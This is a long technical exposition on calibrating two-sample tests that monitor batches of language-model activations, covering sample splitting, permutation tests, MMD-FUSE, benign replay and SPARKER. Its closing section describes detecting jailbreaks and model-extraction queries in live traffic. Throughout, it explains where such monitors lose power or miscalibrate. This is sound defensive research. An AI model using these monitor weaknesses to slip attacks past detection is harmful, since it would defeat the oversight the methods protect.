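Two engineers with the same activations and the same code can reach different verdicts because they split the data differently. *Two-Sample Testing in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) calls this a "p-value lottery", a phrase from earlier work by Meinshausen and colleagues. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) gives a way to measure the problem for one class of split-sample tests. It calculates a margin for how much higher the p-value could be if a second analyst used new random splits of the same data. The second p-value would exceed the first by more than this margin only with a chosen small probability.

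Each engineer's test is valid because the 5% guarantee covers the randomness of the split as well as the data. The guarantee no longer holds if someone tries several splits and reports the smallest p-value, or stops at the first split that gives an alarm, for the same reason that it fails when someone reports only the most extreme layer. Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Ten splits of one batch share data, so the rate is probably lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

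Doubling the average of the p-values gives a valid p-value, however the p-values depend on one another. The average alone is not necessarily valid. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, trace the doubling result to Rüschendorf and note that no factor smaller than 2 works in general.

A monitor that raises an alarm only when twice the average p-value is at most α has a false-alarm rate of at most α. To prove this, we score each p-value p as 2 − 2p/α if p is below α, and as 0 otherwise. Plotted against p, the score forms a triangle with height 2 and base α, so its area is α. When the null hypothesis is true, the expected score of each split is therefore at most α. The expected average score over all the splits is also at most α, even if the splits are dependent. If the average p-value is at most α/2, the average score is at least 2 − 2(α/2)/α = 1. Because the average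 score is non-negative and its expected value is at most α, it reaches 1 with probability at most α.

There are other valid rules, and they can disagree. Suppose four splits give p-values of 0.015, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20.

| Rule | Combined value | Alarm at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest, uncorrected (invalid) | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 × smallest | 0.06 | No |
| 2 × second smallest | 0.04 | Yes |
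| 2 × average | 0.13 | No |

The engineer has to choose the rule before seeing the p-values, because picking whichever rule gives an alarm is another uncorrected search. Twice the average is sensitive to a single bad split, such as the one that gave 0.20 here. Twice the second smallest of the four p-values, a version of twice the median, is less sensitive.

These rules allow for the worst possible dependence between p-values, so they can be too conservative for random splits of one dataset. P-values from such splits are exchangeable, because the order of the splits carries no information. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) shows that exchangeability permits better rules, but only if they depend on that order. A rule that ignores the order still needs the factor of 2.

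Another approach is to average the test statistics instead of the p-values. If each statistic is standard normal and any two have correlation ρ, the average over many splits has a standard deviation of about √ρ. With ρ = 0.2, the one-sided 5% cutoff would fall from 1.64 to about 0.74, so a smaller shift could raise an alarm. But *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) notes that the statistics may not be jointly normal even when each one is normal by itself, in which case this cutoff is wrong. Its method estimates the distribution of the average by subsampling the data.

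Each additional split requires training the detector again. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) reports that 3 to 10 splits are usual for large applications, and that combining splits often recovers some of the power lost to splitting. An engineer who doesn't want to fix the number of splits beforehand can use the algorithm in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics* (2023), which adds splits one at a time and still controls false alarms.

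### How information leaks across the split

The guarantee fails if the training part contains information about which held-out activations are live. This can happen when turns from the same conversation appear in both parts. Suppose the live batch and the reference sample each contain 50 conversations of 20 turns, all from the same population, and the engineer randomly assigns individual turns to the training or held-out part. Nearly every held-out turn then has other turns from its conversation in the training part. A classifier that learns to recognise the conversations by topic or writing style can label most held-out turns correctly even though the population hasn't changed. The engineer should instead keep each conversation on one side of the split. In a permutation test, the engineer should also shuffle the labels of whole conversations, because turns within one conversation are not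 exchangeable with turns from others.

Near-duplicate prompts can cause the same problem if the copies cluster within one sample, as when a user's script keeps resending a request. Suppose 20 of 100 held-out prompts have a close copy from the same sample in the training part. If the classifier labels those 20 correctly and guesses the other 80, it will reach the usual 5% cutoff of 59 correct answers about 63% of the time. Deleting the copies would prevent this, but repetition may itself be a sign of an attack. Keeping each group of copies on one side of the split preserves that evidence.

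The engineer also has to split the reference sample, which is easy to overlook when reusing the same trusted data every day. A detector may memorise the reference points it was trained on and give them unusually normal scores. It won't have memorised new prompts from the same distribution, so a live batch can look different from the reference even if the distribution hasn't changed.

Choices made after training can also cause a leak. An engineer who trains one detector per layer and keeps the layer with the smallest held-out p-value brings back the 32-layer problem, even though the data were split. Choosing the pooling rule, kernel family or split ratio causes the same problem if the choice depends on held-out results. The engineer can avoid this by making these choices within the training part, usually by setting aside a validation portion of it, and then running a single test on the held-out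 part.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a related failure in their own monitor, which is not a two-sample test. The monitor samples random variations of a deployed model's predictions and raises an alarm when they disagree with the model's main prediction more than they did on held-out normal data. A temperature setting controls how random the variations are. Raising the temperature can overfit the monitor to the held-out data, so that it catches every harmful shift but also produces the maximum number of false alarms. Tuning the temperature on detection rates alone would lead an engineer to choose that setting.

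Reusing the held-out part after each redesign is harder to notice because each run looks correct on its own. The engineer tests a detector, gets a p-value of 0.09, changes the network, retrains it on the training part and tests again. The second detector depends on the held-out data through the engineer's decision, so the proof no longer applies to it, and after enough rounds the held-out part is effectively training data.

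It is hard to say how much harm this does in practice. Researchers developed many image classifiers by checking them repeatedly against the CIFAR-10 test set, and those classifiers are less accurate on the newer CIFAR-10.1. Liu and colleagues note that the drop is surprisingly consistent across models, which makes overfitting to the old test set an unlikely cause. They also ran their own test and found that the images in the two sets differ. A monitoring team can avoid the question by developing the detector on old batches, fixing every choice, and then running the final test on held-out data that no one has examined.

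## When is a permutation test valid without splitting?

A permutation test can use the whole live batch to both train and evaluate the detector, and still keep the false-alarm rate at or below the stated level, if every shuffled labelling goes through the same procedure as the true labelling, including training. Training on the true labels and then freezing the detector before shuffling breaks this condition.

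### The theorem and its proof

Pool the reference sample and the live batch, keep the two sample sizes fixed, and draw B random relabellings of the pooled points. Let T₀ be the test statistic for the true labelling and T₁, …, T_B the statistics for the random ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of T₁, …, T_B that are at least as large as T₀) / (B + 1).

If the pooled data are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, and the same procedure computes the statistic for every labelling, then p ≤ α with probability at most α. This holds at any sample size and for any number of permutations B.

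English and colleagues give a short proof by ranks. They hold the pooled points fixed and ignore which of them are live. Under the null hypothesis, the true labelling is then one more random labelling, so T₀ is equally likely to occupy any of the B + 1 places in the list of statistics. The test raises an alarm only if at most α(B + 1) of the statistics, including T₀ itself, are at least as large as T₀. In any list of B + 1 numbers, at most α(B + 1), rounded down, can meet this condition, so the chance that T₀ is one of them is at most α.

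With 199 shuffles, the original statistic has 200 possible ranks among the shuffled ones. A 5% test raises an alarm at 10 of these ranks, so its false-alarm rate is exactly 5% if no statistics tie. Ties can only lower the rate. A 5% test needs at least 19 shuffles to be able to raise an alarm, and a 0.1% test needs at least 999.

The proof holds for any statistic, including the output of a deep network trained from scratch. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023), in *MMD-FUSE*, credit the theorem to earlier work by Hemerik and Goeman and argue that researchers on kernel tests had under-appreciated it. Randomness in training is harmless if the engineer uses the same random seed for every labelling or draws a new one for each. But the guarantee breaks if the true labelling is treated differently, for example if the engineer restarts its training run because the first converged badly, or tunes the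 learning rate on it alone.

In the ten-dimensional example, relearning the direction after every shuffle brings the 5% cutoff close to the correct value of 18.31. Retraining can also detect a shift in the mean more often than splitting does. In large samples, if the retrained test detects a shift 80% of the time, a test that learns the direction on half the data and looks for a difference along it in the other half detects the same shift about 60% of the time. With 4,096 dimensions, the rates are 80% and about 55%.

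### Three points against three

A permutation test is still valid but has no power when its learner can fit any labels, as a small example shows. Suppose the reference sample and the live batch contain three activations each. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six are live, so the engineer can try them all. The p-value is the fraction of the 20 labellings whose statistic is at least as large as the true labelling's, so it cannot be lower than 1/20.

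Suppose the statistic is a linear classifier's accuracy on the six points it trained on. The points are numbered t = 1 to 6, and each has d coordinates, t, t², …, tᵈ. A linear classifier on these coordinates computes a polynomial of degree d in t, which changes sign at most d times. It can therefore separate a labelling perfectly if the labels, read in order, switch between "reference" and "live" at most d times.

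| Coordinates (d) | Labellings separated perfectly, out of 20 | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 14 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 18 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.00 |

With five coordinates, the classifier scores 100% on every labelling. All 20 statistics tie, so p = 20/20 = 1 whatever the live activations are.

More data helps if the learner stays the same. With ten points in each sample, the five-coordinate classifier separates only 3,422 of the 184,756 labellings, so the p-value can fall to 0.019. With 19 coordinates, the classifier separates every labelling and they all tie again, and activations have thousands of coordinates.

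Ties can also occur without any training. English and colleagues blend pairs of points from the two samples, add noise, and measure how much the result changes when the samples swap roles. As the blending and noise shrink to zero, this measure reaches its maximum, log 2, for any two samples with no points in common, even if both come from the same distribution. The noise must therefore be large enough to blur individual points together.

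Their paper also gives a simple bound on missed detections. Let q be the probability that a random labelling scores at least as high as the true one when a real difference exists. The probability of no alarm is then at most

B · q / (α(B + 1), rounded down).

With 199 shuffles and a 5% level, the probability that the test misses a change is at most 19.9q, where q is the probability that a detector trained on shuffled labels scores at least as well as the real one. If q is 1%, the test misses the change at most 20% of the time. If the learner can fit every labelling, q is 1, so the bound is uninformative.

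### Retraining for every shuffle

An engineer can avoid these ties by scoring the detector on held-out points and rerunning the whole process, including the split, for every shuffle. The 2021 version of Ramdas and colleagues' paper on classification accuracy, with Ilmun Kim as first author, compares this scheme with one that needs less computation. Both train a classifier on one half of the data and measure its accuracy on the other.

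- Half-permutation shuffles only the held-out labels, as in the split tests described earlier, so it needs one round of training.
- Full permutation pools all the data, shuffles every label, splits again, trains a new classifier and scores it. It needs a round of training for each shuffle.

Both are valid at any sample size. When the test statistic is accuracy, half-permutation needs no random shuffles, because the number of correct live predictions follows a known distribution (the hypergeometric) once the classifier's predictions are fixed. English and colleagues calculate the p-value for their classifier baseline this way.

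In the 2016 version of their paper, Ramdas and colleagues preferred full permutation. They argued that half-permutation tests whether one particular classifier beats chance, while full permutation tests whether the procedure can learn any classifier that does. They gave no formal analysis to support this preference and expected only minor differences in performance. The 2021 version suggests that full permutation may have more power, because the shuffled accuracies can take more values, which makes the threshold less conservative. It also proves that both schemes eventually detect any change that lets the classifier beat chance by a fixed margin, with as few as 20 shuffles at the 5% level. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) also finds both schemes valid in a related problem, and finds that half-permutation takes less computation and is easier to analyse.

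Neither scheme recovers the data lost to the split. For high-dimensional Gaussian samples of equal size that differ only in their means, Ramdas and colleagues show that a test based on split-sample accuracy has an efficiency of 1/√π, or about 0.564, relative to the best test, so it needs about 1.77 times as many activations for the same power. Splitting multiplies the number needed by about 1.41 (√2), and counting correct answers instead of measuring distances multiplies it by about 1.25.

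With full permutation, the engineer can also drop the split and score the classifier on its own training data. Ramdas and colleagues tried this with 200 points per sample, 200 dimensions and 200 shuffles. The unsplit test had slightly less power than the split test for both classifiers, although in further simulations it tended to do better in low dimensions or with small samples. In 200 dimensions, a classifier that assigns points to the nearer sample mean would label about 76% of its training points correctly by chance. Unsplit tests based on the distance between the sample means had more power than either accuracy test. So dropping the split helps only if the statistic makes good use of the extra data.

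Retraining also lets an engineer avoid relying on a single random split. *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) treats held-out accuracy as a function of the whole labelled dataset, including the training step. An engineer can extend that function to average accuracy over ten splits, then repeat the training and testing on all ten for every shuffle. The shuffled averages then reflect the dependence between splits, so the test needs no correction such as doubling the average p-value.

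The obstacle is computing time, because the detector has to be retrained for every shuffle. If training takes one minute, the true labelling and 999 shuffles take almost 17 hours, and averaging over ten splits takes about a week. A linear probe that trains in a tenth of a second needs less than two minutes for the same 1,000 runs. In their brain-imaging work, Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues built null distributions of 1,000 values. One round of ten-fold cross-validation took about as much computing as ten ordinary runs, so they ran only 100 rounds for that method and counted each fold as a separate value. Biggs and colleagues note that the developers of the deep-kernel test considered retraining the kernel for each permutation but dismissed it as computationally infeasible. A monitor would also have to repeat the work for each new live batch, unless it takes its null distribution from stored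 benign batches.

### Learning with the labels hidden

An engineer can train once and still satisfy the theorem if training doesn't use the labels. Shuffling changes the labels but not the pooled points, so a procedure that uses only the points would return the same features after every shuffle, and training it once is equivalent to retraining it each time.

Biggs and colleagues use this argument to justify the median-distance rule for a kernel's width. The argument also covers much more complex methods, such as an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress each input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. The test can still use the whole live batch.

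The labels can also leak in less obvious ways. If the engineer trains on the reference sample first and the live batch second, the network may fit the later points better, so the training order reveals the labels. Standardising each sample separately also uses the labels. The engineer should pool and shuffle the points before doing anything else.

But training without labels finds what varies most, which may have little to do with what changed. Suppose 1% of 1,000 live prompts are abnormal and the reference sample contains another 1,000 prompts. Only 10 of the 2,000 pooled points are abnormal, so an autoencoder can have low average reconstruction error without capturing whatever sets them apart.

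*MMD-FUSE* includes an experiment in which a simple label-free rule, choosing the kernel width from the median distance between points, gives a test with very low power. Both distributions have four widely separated clusters and differ only in the spread of one. The median distance mostly reflects the gaps between clusters, so the kernel is far too wide to detect the difference.

### A soft maximum over kernels

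*MMD-FUSE* deals with this by trying many kernel widths at once. It takes the range of widths from the pooled distances, without labels, and computes the MMD for each kernel on all the data. It then combines the results into one statistic:

FUSE = (1/λ) · log( sum over kernels k of wₖ · exp(λ · MMDₖ² / √Nₖ) ).

The weights wₖ are fixed in advance and add up to 1. The term Nₖ puts the kernels on a comparable scale. It depends on the similarities between all pooled points, so shuffling the labels does not change it. The number λ controls how closely the result follows the largest value.

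Suppose ten kernels have equal weight and λ is 100. If one kernel gives a scaled value of 0.10 and the rest give 0, the statistic is about 0.077. If all ten give 0.10, it is 0.10. A plain maximum would be 0.10 in both cases, so it would not reflect the agreement between kernels.

A plain maximum would still be valid if the engineer recomputed it for every shuffle. But *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) points out that adding kernels, even irrelevant ones, raises the maximum, which reduces power. With r equally weighted kernels, the soft maximum is at most log(r)/λ below the plain one. In the worst case, the difference needed to guarantee a given power also grows only with log r, which rises from 3.0 at 20 kernels to 6.9 at 1,000. In one simulation with 500 points per sample, the test maintained its power as the number of kernels rose from 10 to 1,000.

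The soft maximum acts as a small learner. Biggs and colleagues show that, without the scaling by Nₖ, it equals the result of choosing the best weighted average of the kernels, minus a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The true labelling and each shuffled one get their own best weights, so the method retrains for every shuffle. This takes little compute because a formula gives the answer directly.

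Biggs and colleagues compared several tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the two similar image collections described earlier. Tests that split the data used about half the images for training, and the others used all 2,021 images from each collection for testing.

| Test | Splits the data? | Power at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-FUSE | No | 93.7% |
| MMDAgg | No | 88.3% |
| Deep kernel | Yes | 74.4% |
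| Gaussian kernel, median width | No | 67.8% |
| Classifier accuracy | Yes | 45.2% |

A single kernel with a rule-of-thumb width came close to a trained deep kernel here, probably because its test used almost twice as many images. But on galaxy photographs with 12,288 numbers each, the deep kernel had more power than MMD-FUSE in the experiment that increased the number of images. Splitting the data to learn a kernel can be worthwhile when data are plentiful and standard kernels have trouble detecting the difference.

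### Many tests, one false-alarm rate

MMDAgg, the second test in the table, runs a separate permutation test for each kernel on the full data and raises an alarm if any of them does. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it makes each kernel's threshold stricter, using a second set of permutations to find how strict the thresholds must be. Similar kernels tend to raise alarms together, so the adjustment can be milder than dividing 5% by the number of kernels. Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2023) prove in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* that the method controls false alarms at every sample size. The second set of permutations roughly doubles the running time compared with MMD-FUSE.

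The same idea solves the problem of choosing among 32 layers. English and colleagues combine several statistics by rank, which puts them on a common scale without a normalising term. For each layer, the engineer ranks all the labellings, true and shuffled, by their statistic. Each labelling then has 32 ranks, and the best of these becomes its final statistic. Comparing the true labelling's best rank with those of the shuffled labellings gives a valid p-value for the most extreme layer, however closely the layers agree.

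This needs many shuffles. With 199 shuffles, up to 32 labellings can rank first in some layer, so the p-value could be as high as 32/200 = 0.16 even when the change is obvious. With 1,999, the same ties give a p-value of at most 0.016. English and colleagues use 1,999 shuffles and a soft maximum of the ranks, which also depends on the other statistics.

### Adding labels back

RL-TST, short for representation-learning two-sample testing, combines hidden labels with a split. Tian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing*, designed it to recover the discriminating power that label-free training gives up. The method has three steps:

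1. Train an autoencoder on all the data without labels.
2. Split the data and, on the training part, use the labels to train a classifier or a deep kernel on top of the autoencoder's features.
3. Freeze everything and run a permutation test on the held-out part.

Shuffling the held-out labels is still valid because the features depend on the held-out points but not on their labels. In simulations, the false-alarm rate stayed around the intended 5%. There were only 100 trials per setting, too few to rule out a modest excess, so the theorem is the better reason to trust the test.

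Tian and colleagues compared real images with computer-generated ones, using handwritten digits and photographs from ImageNet. The table gives power at the 5% level, and the column headings show the number of images from each source. The "classifier output" tests compare the average raw outputs of a classifier instead of counting its correct answers.

| Test | Digits, 200 | Photographs, 200 | Photographs, 800 |
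|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier output, split | 25% | 15% | 70% |
| Classifier output, RL-TST | 49% | 40% | 75% |
| Deep kernel, split | 29% | 21% | 78% |
| Deep kernel, RL-TST | 42% | 33% | 89% |
| MMD-FUSE | 32% | 23% | 79% |

The autoencoder helped every split test in the table, with the largest gains in small samples. But the classifier version did worse than MMD-FUSE at 800 photographs. The gains may be smaller on a language model's activations, because the model has already learned a representation from far more text than a live batch contains.

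Tian and colleagues also tried semi-supervised learning, which uses the unlabelled points more directly, for instance by guessing their labels. With 60 simulated points from two easily separated distributions, a hybrid of such methods raised a classifier test's power from 64% to 99%. With 4,000 points from distributions that overlapped more, the hybrid reduced power from 97% to 58%. A monitor is more likely to face overlapping distributions, since most live traffic resembles the reference even during an attack.

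### Cost and power compared

The table counts rounds of training for a single live batch with 199 shuffles and an even split.

| Scheme | Labelled data used for learning | Data tested | Rounds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, shuffle the held-out labels | Half | Half | 1 |
| Split, retrain for each shuffle | Half | Half | 200 |
| No split, retrain for each shuffle | All | All | 200 |
| Features learned with labels hidden | None | All | 1 |
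| MMD-FUSE with standard kernels | All, for kernel weights only | All | None |
| RL-TST | Half | Half | 2 |

Tests without a trained network also take computing time. The work in MMD-FUSE grows with the number of kernels, the number of shuffles and the square of the sample size, so doubling the sample size quadruples the work. The CIFAR comparison, with 20 kernels, 2,000 shuffles and 2,021 images per sample, takes about 330 billion basic steps, and MMDAgg needs about twice as many. Graphics processors handle this easily, and Biggs and colleagues report that their experiments took a couple of hours in total.

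For a small live batch, MMD-FUSE on the activations or a linear probe retrained for each shuffle is a sensible first choice, because both use every live prompt and finish quickly. The probe needs a strong penalty on large weights and a statistic other than training accuracy, or it will fit every labelling equally well. A deep detector is usually too slow to retrain hundreds of times per batch, so it needs a data split, preferably with features learned from all the unlabelled data.

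## Can a detector be retrained on every batch and stay calibrated?

A detector can be retrained on every batch and stay calibrated if the engineer uses benign replay, which means also retraining it on many benign batches and comparing the live score with theirs. A detector trained to separate the live batch from the reference sample, then scored on that same batch, will always find some difference. Benign replay measures how large a difference the same training finds when nothing has changed. It uses the whole live batch for both training and testing. It also suits detectors that are slow to train better than permuting the pooled data, because the engineer can do the repeated training in advance, but it needs a lot of benign data.

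### How benign replay works

1. Fix the reference sample and the whole training procedure, including its settings.
2. Collect B benign batches of the same size as a live batch. For each one, train a new detector to separate it from the reference, score the detector on the batch it trained on, and store the score. Call the scores T₁ to T_B.
3. When a live batch arrives, train and score a detector in the same way to get T₀.
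4. Compute the p-value with the permutation-test formula, using T₁ to T_B in place of the shuffled statistics.

The p-value is exact if the live batch and the benign batches are exchangeable given the reference sample. With the reference sample fixed, each score comes from applying the same procedure to one batch, so the scores are exchangeable too. The rank argument for permutation tests then applies unchanged. Overfitting does not invalidate the p-value, because it inflates all the scores alike.

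Here, whole batches must be exchangeable, whereas an ordinary permutation test requires individual activations to be exchangeable. Turns within a conversation can therefore depend on one another. The reference can also come from a slightly different mix of users, because the same mismatch affects every score. A mismatch can still reduce power, since the detector may learn it instead of the attack.

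Benign replay takes much less computing than permutation. A team that tests one batch a day with 299 comparisons would train 109,500 detectors a year by permutation, but 664 by benign replay. If the developer updates the model, the team has to run the stored prompts through the new version and repeat the replays.

If the team reuses one set of replays all year, its threshold can be too low or too high for the whole year, because the 5% guarantee holds on average over the benign batches the team might have collected. The actual false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 5% with 99 replays, and about 1.3 points with 300.

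### Drawing the benign batches from one pool

Exact ranks require separate benign batches, and 300 batches of 1,000 prompts use 300,000 prompts. A team with less data can draw its replay batches repeatedly from one finite pool, but the p-value is only approximate. The replays share prompts with one another and reflect whatever is unusual about the pool, while the live batch does neither.

The error is usually small if the pool is much larger than the batches and the reference. It can be severe if the engineer draws the replay batches from the reference sample. Suppose the reference has 10,000 activations, each batch has 1,000, and every coordinate has variance 1. A replay batch's average differs from the reference average only by the batch's sampling noise, which has variance 1/1,000 per coordinate. For a new benign batch, the reference's sampling noise adds another 1/10,000, so the score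 is 10% higher on average. In the earlier ten-dimensional example, this raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 8%. In 1,000 dimensions, it raises the rate to about 70%, because the scores vary by only a few per cent from batch to batch.

Drawing individual prompts at random also hides differences between days. Suppose 10% of prompts are about programming on average, but the daily share has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. In random batches of 1,000 prompts from the pool, the standard deviation would be only about 0.9 points. A monitor that raised an alarm when the share exceeded the 95th percentile of these replays would do so on about 31% of ordinary days. Replaying whole days avoids this problem.

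### How SPARKER scores a batch

SPARKER, the detector that Grosso and colleagues built, is a worked example of benign replay. It consists of a few Gaussian kernels, usually five, that move through the activation space during training and settle where the live batch and the reference differ. Each kernel kᵢ(x) is close to 1 near its centre and falls towards 0 further away. The detector's output at a point x is

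f(x) = sum over i of aᵢ · kᵢ(x)² / (k₁(x) + … + k₅(x)).

aᵢ is positive where there is an excess of live points and negative where there is a shortage. Dividing by the total makes the kernels compete, so they spread out instead of all settling on the same anomaly.

Training adjusts the centres and the aᵢ to minimise

L = w · (sum over reference points of (e^f(x) − 1)) − (sum over live points of f(x)),

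where w is the live batch size divided by the reference size. With unlimited data and a flexible enough f, the minimum is where f(x) equals the logarithm of the live density divided by the reference density. Grosso and colleagues call L the Neyman-Pearson loss, because the resulting test compares the likelihood of the live data under two hypotheses. The test statistic is T = −2L, so the training loss is also the batch's score.

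A simplified case shows what this measures. Suppose f equals a constant c inside one region and 0 everywhere else. If the reference predicts E live points in the region and O appear, the loss is E(e^c − 1) − Oc. It is lowest when e^c = O/E, which gives

T = 2[O · log(O/E) − (O − E)].

With 20 points where the reference predicts 10, T is about 7.7. For a region chosen beforehand, that is well above the usual 5% cutoff of 3.84. But suppose the detector can search 100 separate regions, each with 10 expected points. If the counts are independent and Poisson, at least one region will contain 20 or more points in about 29% of unchanged batches. The replayed detectors run the same search, so a cutoff set from their scores is higher by the right amount.

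The width of the kernels matters because wide ones find broad changes and narrow ones find small clusters. SPARKER begins with very wide kernels and narrows them steadily during training, saving a copy of the detector at several widths. At each width it compares the live score with the replayed scores to get a p-value. It then combines the widths into one number,

½ · (−log of the smallest p-value) + ½ · (average of −log p over all widths),

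which rewards both one strong result and agreement between widths. This number is not itself a p-value. SPARKER computes it for every replay as well, and the rank of the live batch's number among them gives the final p-value.

### Where the published calibration falls short of exact

Like the published deep-kernel test, the paper's main algorithm leaves out the added 1, so its p-value can be exactly zero. With 300 replays, the omission raises the false-alarm rate to 16/301, or 5.3%, at the 5% level, and to 1/301, or 0.33%, at the 0.1% level. An appendix to the paper gives the formula with the added 1, and engineers should use that version.

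The way the algorithm combines widths has a smaller flaw. It ranks each replay within a list that includes that replay, but ranks the live batch against a list that excludes the live batch. Ranking all 301 batches together at every width would treat them identically and require almost no extra computation.

Grosso and colleagues also chose the training length, the penalty on large weights and the limit on the aᵢ separately for each application, so that scores behaved well on anomaly-free data. This tuning doesn't use the live batch, but it should use different benign batches from those that set the threshold. Otherwise the settings will have been tuned on every batch being compared except the live one.

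One application compared 10,000 real images with 100,000 generated ones, and drew both the references and the replay batches from a pool of 300,000 generated images. Separate batches for 300 replays would have required 3 million images. An engineer who copies this design should keep each replay batch from overlapping with its reference, because if the two were drawn independently, about a third of the batch would also appear in the reference and the replays would look too normal.

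Grosso and colleagues report that the p-values were uniform on anomaly-free data and that the false-alarm rate matched the intended 5%. This is good evidence for the simulated benchmarks, where new data can be generated as needed. This kind of check cannot reveal a problem with a finite pool of data if the test batches come from the same pool.

### What SPARKER detects

Grosso and colleagues mixed lines from Dante's *Divine Comedy* with imitations by Llama-3-70B, in batches of 1,000 lines. They represented each line by 384 numbers from a separate sentence encoder. When 5% of the lines were imitations, SPARKER detected them in almost every trial at the 5% false-alarm level, at least five times as often as any other method tested. One of SPARKER's kernels had converged on lines that began "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), a phrase that Dante never uses.

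SPARKER was tested on ordinary photographs mixed with photographs of striped textures, using the 1,000 outputs of an image classifier as features. With 10 striped images in a batch of 1,000, it raised an alarm in 46% of trials. Each power figure comes from 100 trials, so the standard error here is about 5 percentage points.

In the simulated benchmarks, power depends on where the abnormal points lie as well as how many there are. The table compares a five-kernel SPARKER with an approximate MMD test that combines several fixed kernel widths. Both tests use a 5% false-alarm level and 300 replays.

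| Change | Batch size | Abnormal fraction | SPARKER | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension, cluster in a crowded region | 2,000 | 4.5% | 92% | 100% |
| 1 dimension, cluster in the tail | 2,000 | 0.5% | 80% | 8% |
| 1 dimension, cluster in the far tail | 2,000 | 0.25% | 86% | 7% |
| 2 dimensions, cluster in a crowded region | 4,000 | 1% | 27% | 28% |
| 2 dimensions, cluster in empty space | 4,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 18% |
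| 2 dimensions, one large cluster becomes narrower | 4,000 | Not rare | 37% | 91% |

SPARKER found five abnormal points among 2,000 more often than it found 40 among 4,000, because the five lay where the reference had almost no points. Retraining helped little or not at all in crowded regions, and the fixed kernels did much better when a large part of the data changed slightly. A monitoring team might therefore run both tests, combine their scores, and calibrate the combined score on the same replays.

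A larger detector can also have less power. On a five-dimensional particle-physics benchmark, power against one rare signal fell from 70% with two kernels to 47% with five and 21% with 50. Extra kernels fit more of the chance fluctuations in the replays, which raises the threshold. An engineer who is unsure which size to use can combine the scores from several sizes into one and calibrate the combined score, as the paper recommends.

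The calibration applies to the alarm for the whole batch, not to the individual points the detector highlights. To flag points at a controlled rate, Grosso and colleagues train on one half of the data, score the other half, and then swap the halves. In the first benchmark in the table, this flagged 22% of the abnormal points at a false-alarm rate of 5% per point. Four standard outlier detectors flagged none of them, since the abnormal points were in a crowded region, where a single point is not unusual by itself.

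### The price of a strict level

As with shuffles, B replays cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), but each replay also uses up benign data.

| Replays | Smallest possible p-value | Benign prompts needed for separate batches of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 19,000 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 100,000 |
| 300 | 0.33% | 300,000 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 999,000 |

SPARKER trains for 40,000 to 100,000 steps per run, depending on the application, so the 999 replays for a 0.1% level would take between 40 million and 100 million steps. Permutation needs as many runs for this level but no extra benign data.

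Even with 999 replays, the threshold is unreliable if the team keeps it for many batches, because it depends only on the highest score. The actual false-alarm rate will exceed 0.1% for about 37% of possible sets of replays, and 0.3% for about 5% of them. With 9,999 replays, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, which varies much less. An engineer could instead fit a smooth curve to a few hundred scores and extrapolate, but the guarantee would then depend on the curve being accurate beyond those scores.

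### Jailbreaks, model extraction and fixed features

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, uses a calibrated, adaptive test to find jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training, when they are a small fraction of otherwise benign traffic. According to the abstract, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a collection of Llama 3 jailbreaks. The abstract does not give the attack fractions or detection rates.

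The test also returns the features that set the attacks apart. These split the jailbreaks into two groups, direct requests and requests inside scaffolding, which lie along nearly perpendicular directions. This is evidence against the idea that a single direction in the activations governs whether a model refuses. It also suggests an advantage of learning from each batch, because a probe built around one direction could miss one of the groups.

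Retraining is not always necessary. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, look for customers who query a model repeatedly in order to train a copy of it. They turn each query into a vector with a small, fixed sentence encoder, and compare windows of 1,500 queries with benign traffic using an MMD test. The alarm threshold is the 95th percentile of 1,000 comparisons between benign windows. Averaged over 14 pairings of attack and benign queries, the results were:

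| Attack queries in the window | Alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false-alarm rate is far below the intended 5%, probably because the live score averages 20 comparisons with different reference windows, while each benign score used to set the threshold comes from a single comparison. If the reference windows were independent, the averaging would cut the standard deviation of the score by almost half. For roughly normal scores, a threshold meant for 5% would then produce false alarms about 0.1% of the time. This mismatch makes the test too cautious, but the opposite mismatch would break the false-alarm guarantee. Averaging the benign scores in the same way would lower the threshold and should detect more of the 5% attacks.

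Detection rates are comparable only at the same false-alarm rate. In this study, a rival method based on each query's distance from typical benign queries detected 70.5% of the 5% attacks, more than the MMD test did, but it raised false alarms on 14.2% of benign windows.

Another way to gain power without retraining is to choose a statistic that suits the attack. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) study adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool a classifier. An MMD test on the classifier's features detected 91% of fully adversarial batches of 100 images, 78% of batches of 50 and 59% of batches of 20. USAD instead measures how spread out the features are and how they vary when random noise is added to the images, and sets its threshold by permutation. At one attack strength, it detected nearly every batch of 10 images, and its power was at least 24.8 percentage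 points higher than that of the other methods.

USAD measures spread as 1 minus the average similarity between different points in a sample. With the kernel from the earlier example, 2^(−|a−b|), the samples {0, 1} and {3, 4} both have a spread of 1/2, so this measure misses the shift in location between them. It separates {0, 1} from {−1, 2}, which has the same mean but a spread of 7/8. Adversarial images tend to differ from clean ones in spread, but jailbreak prompts may not.

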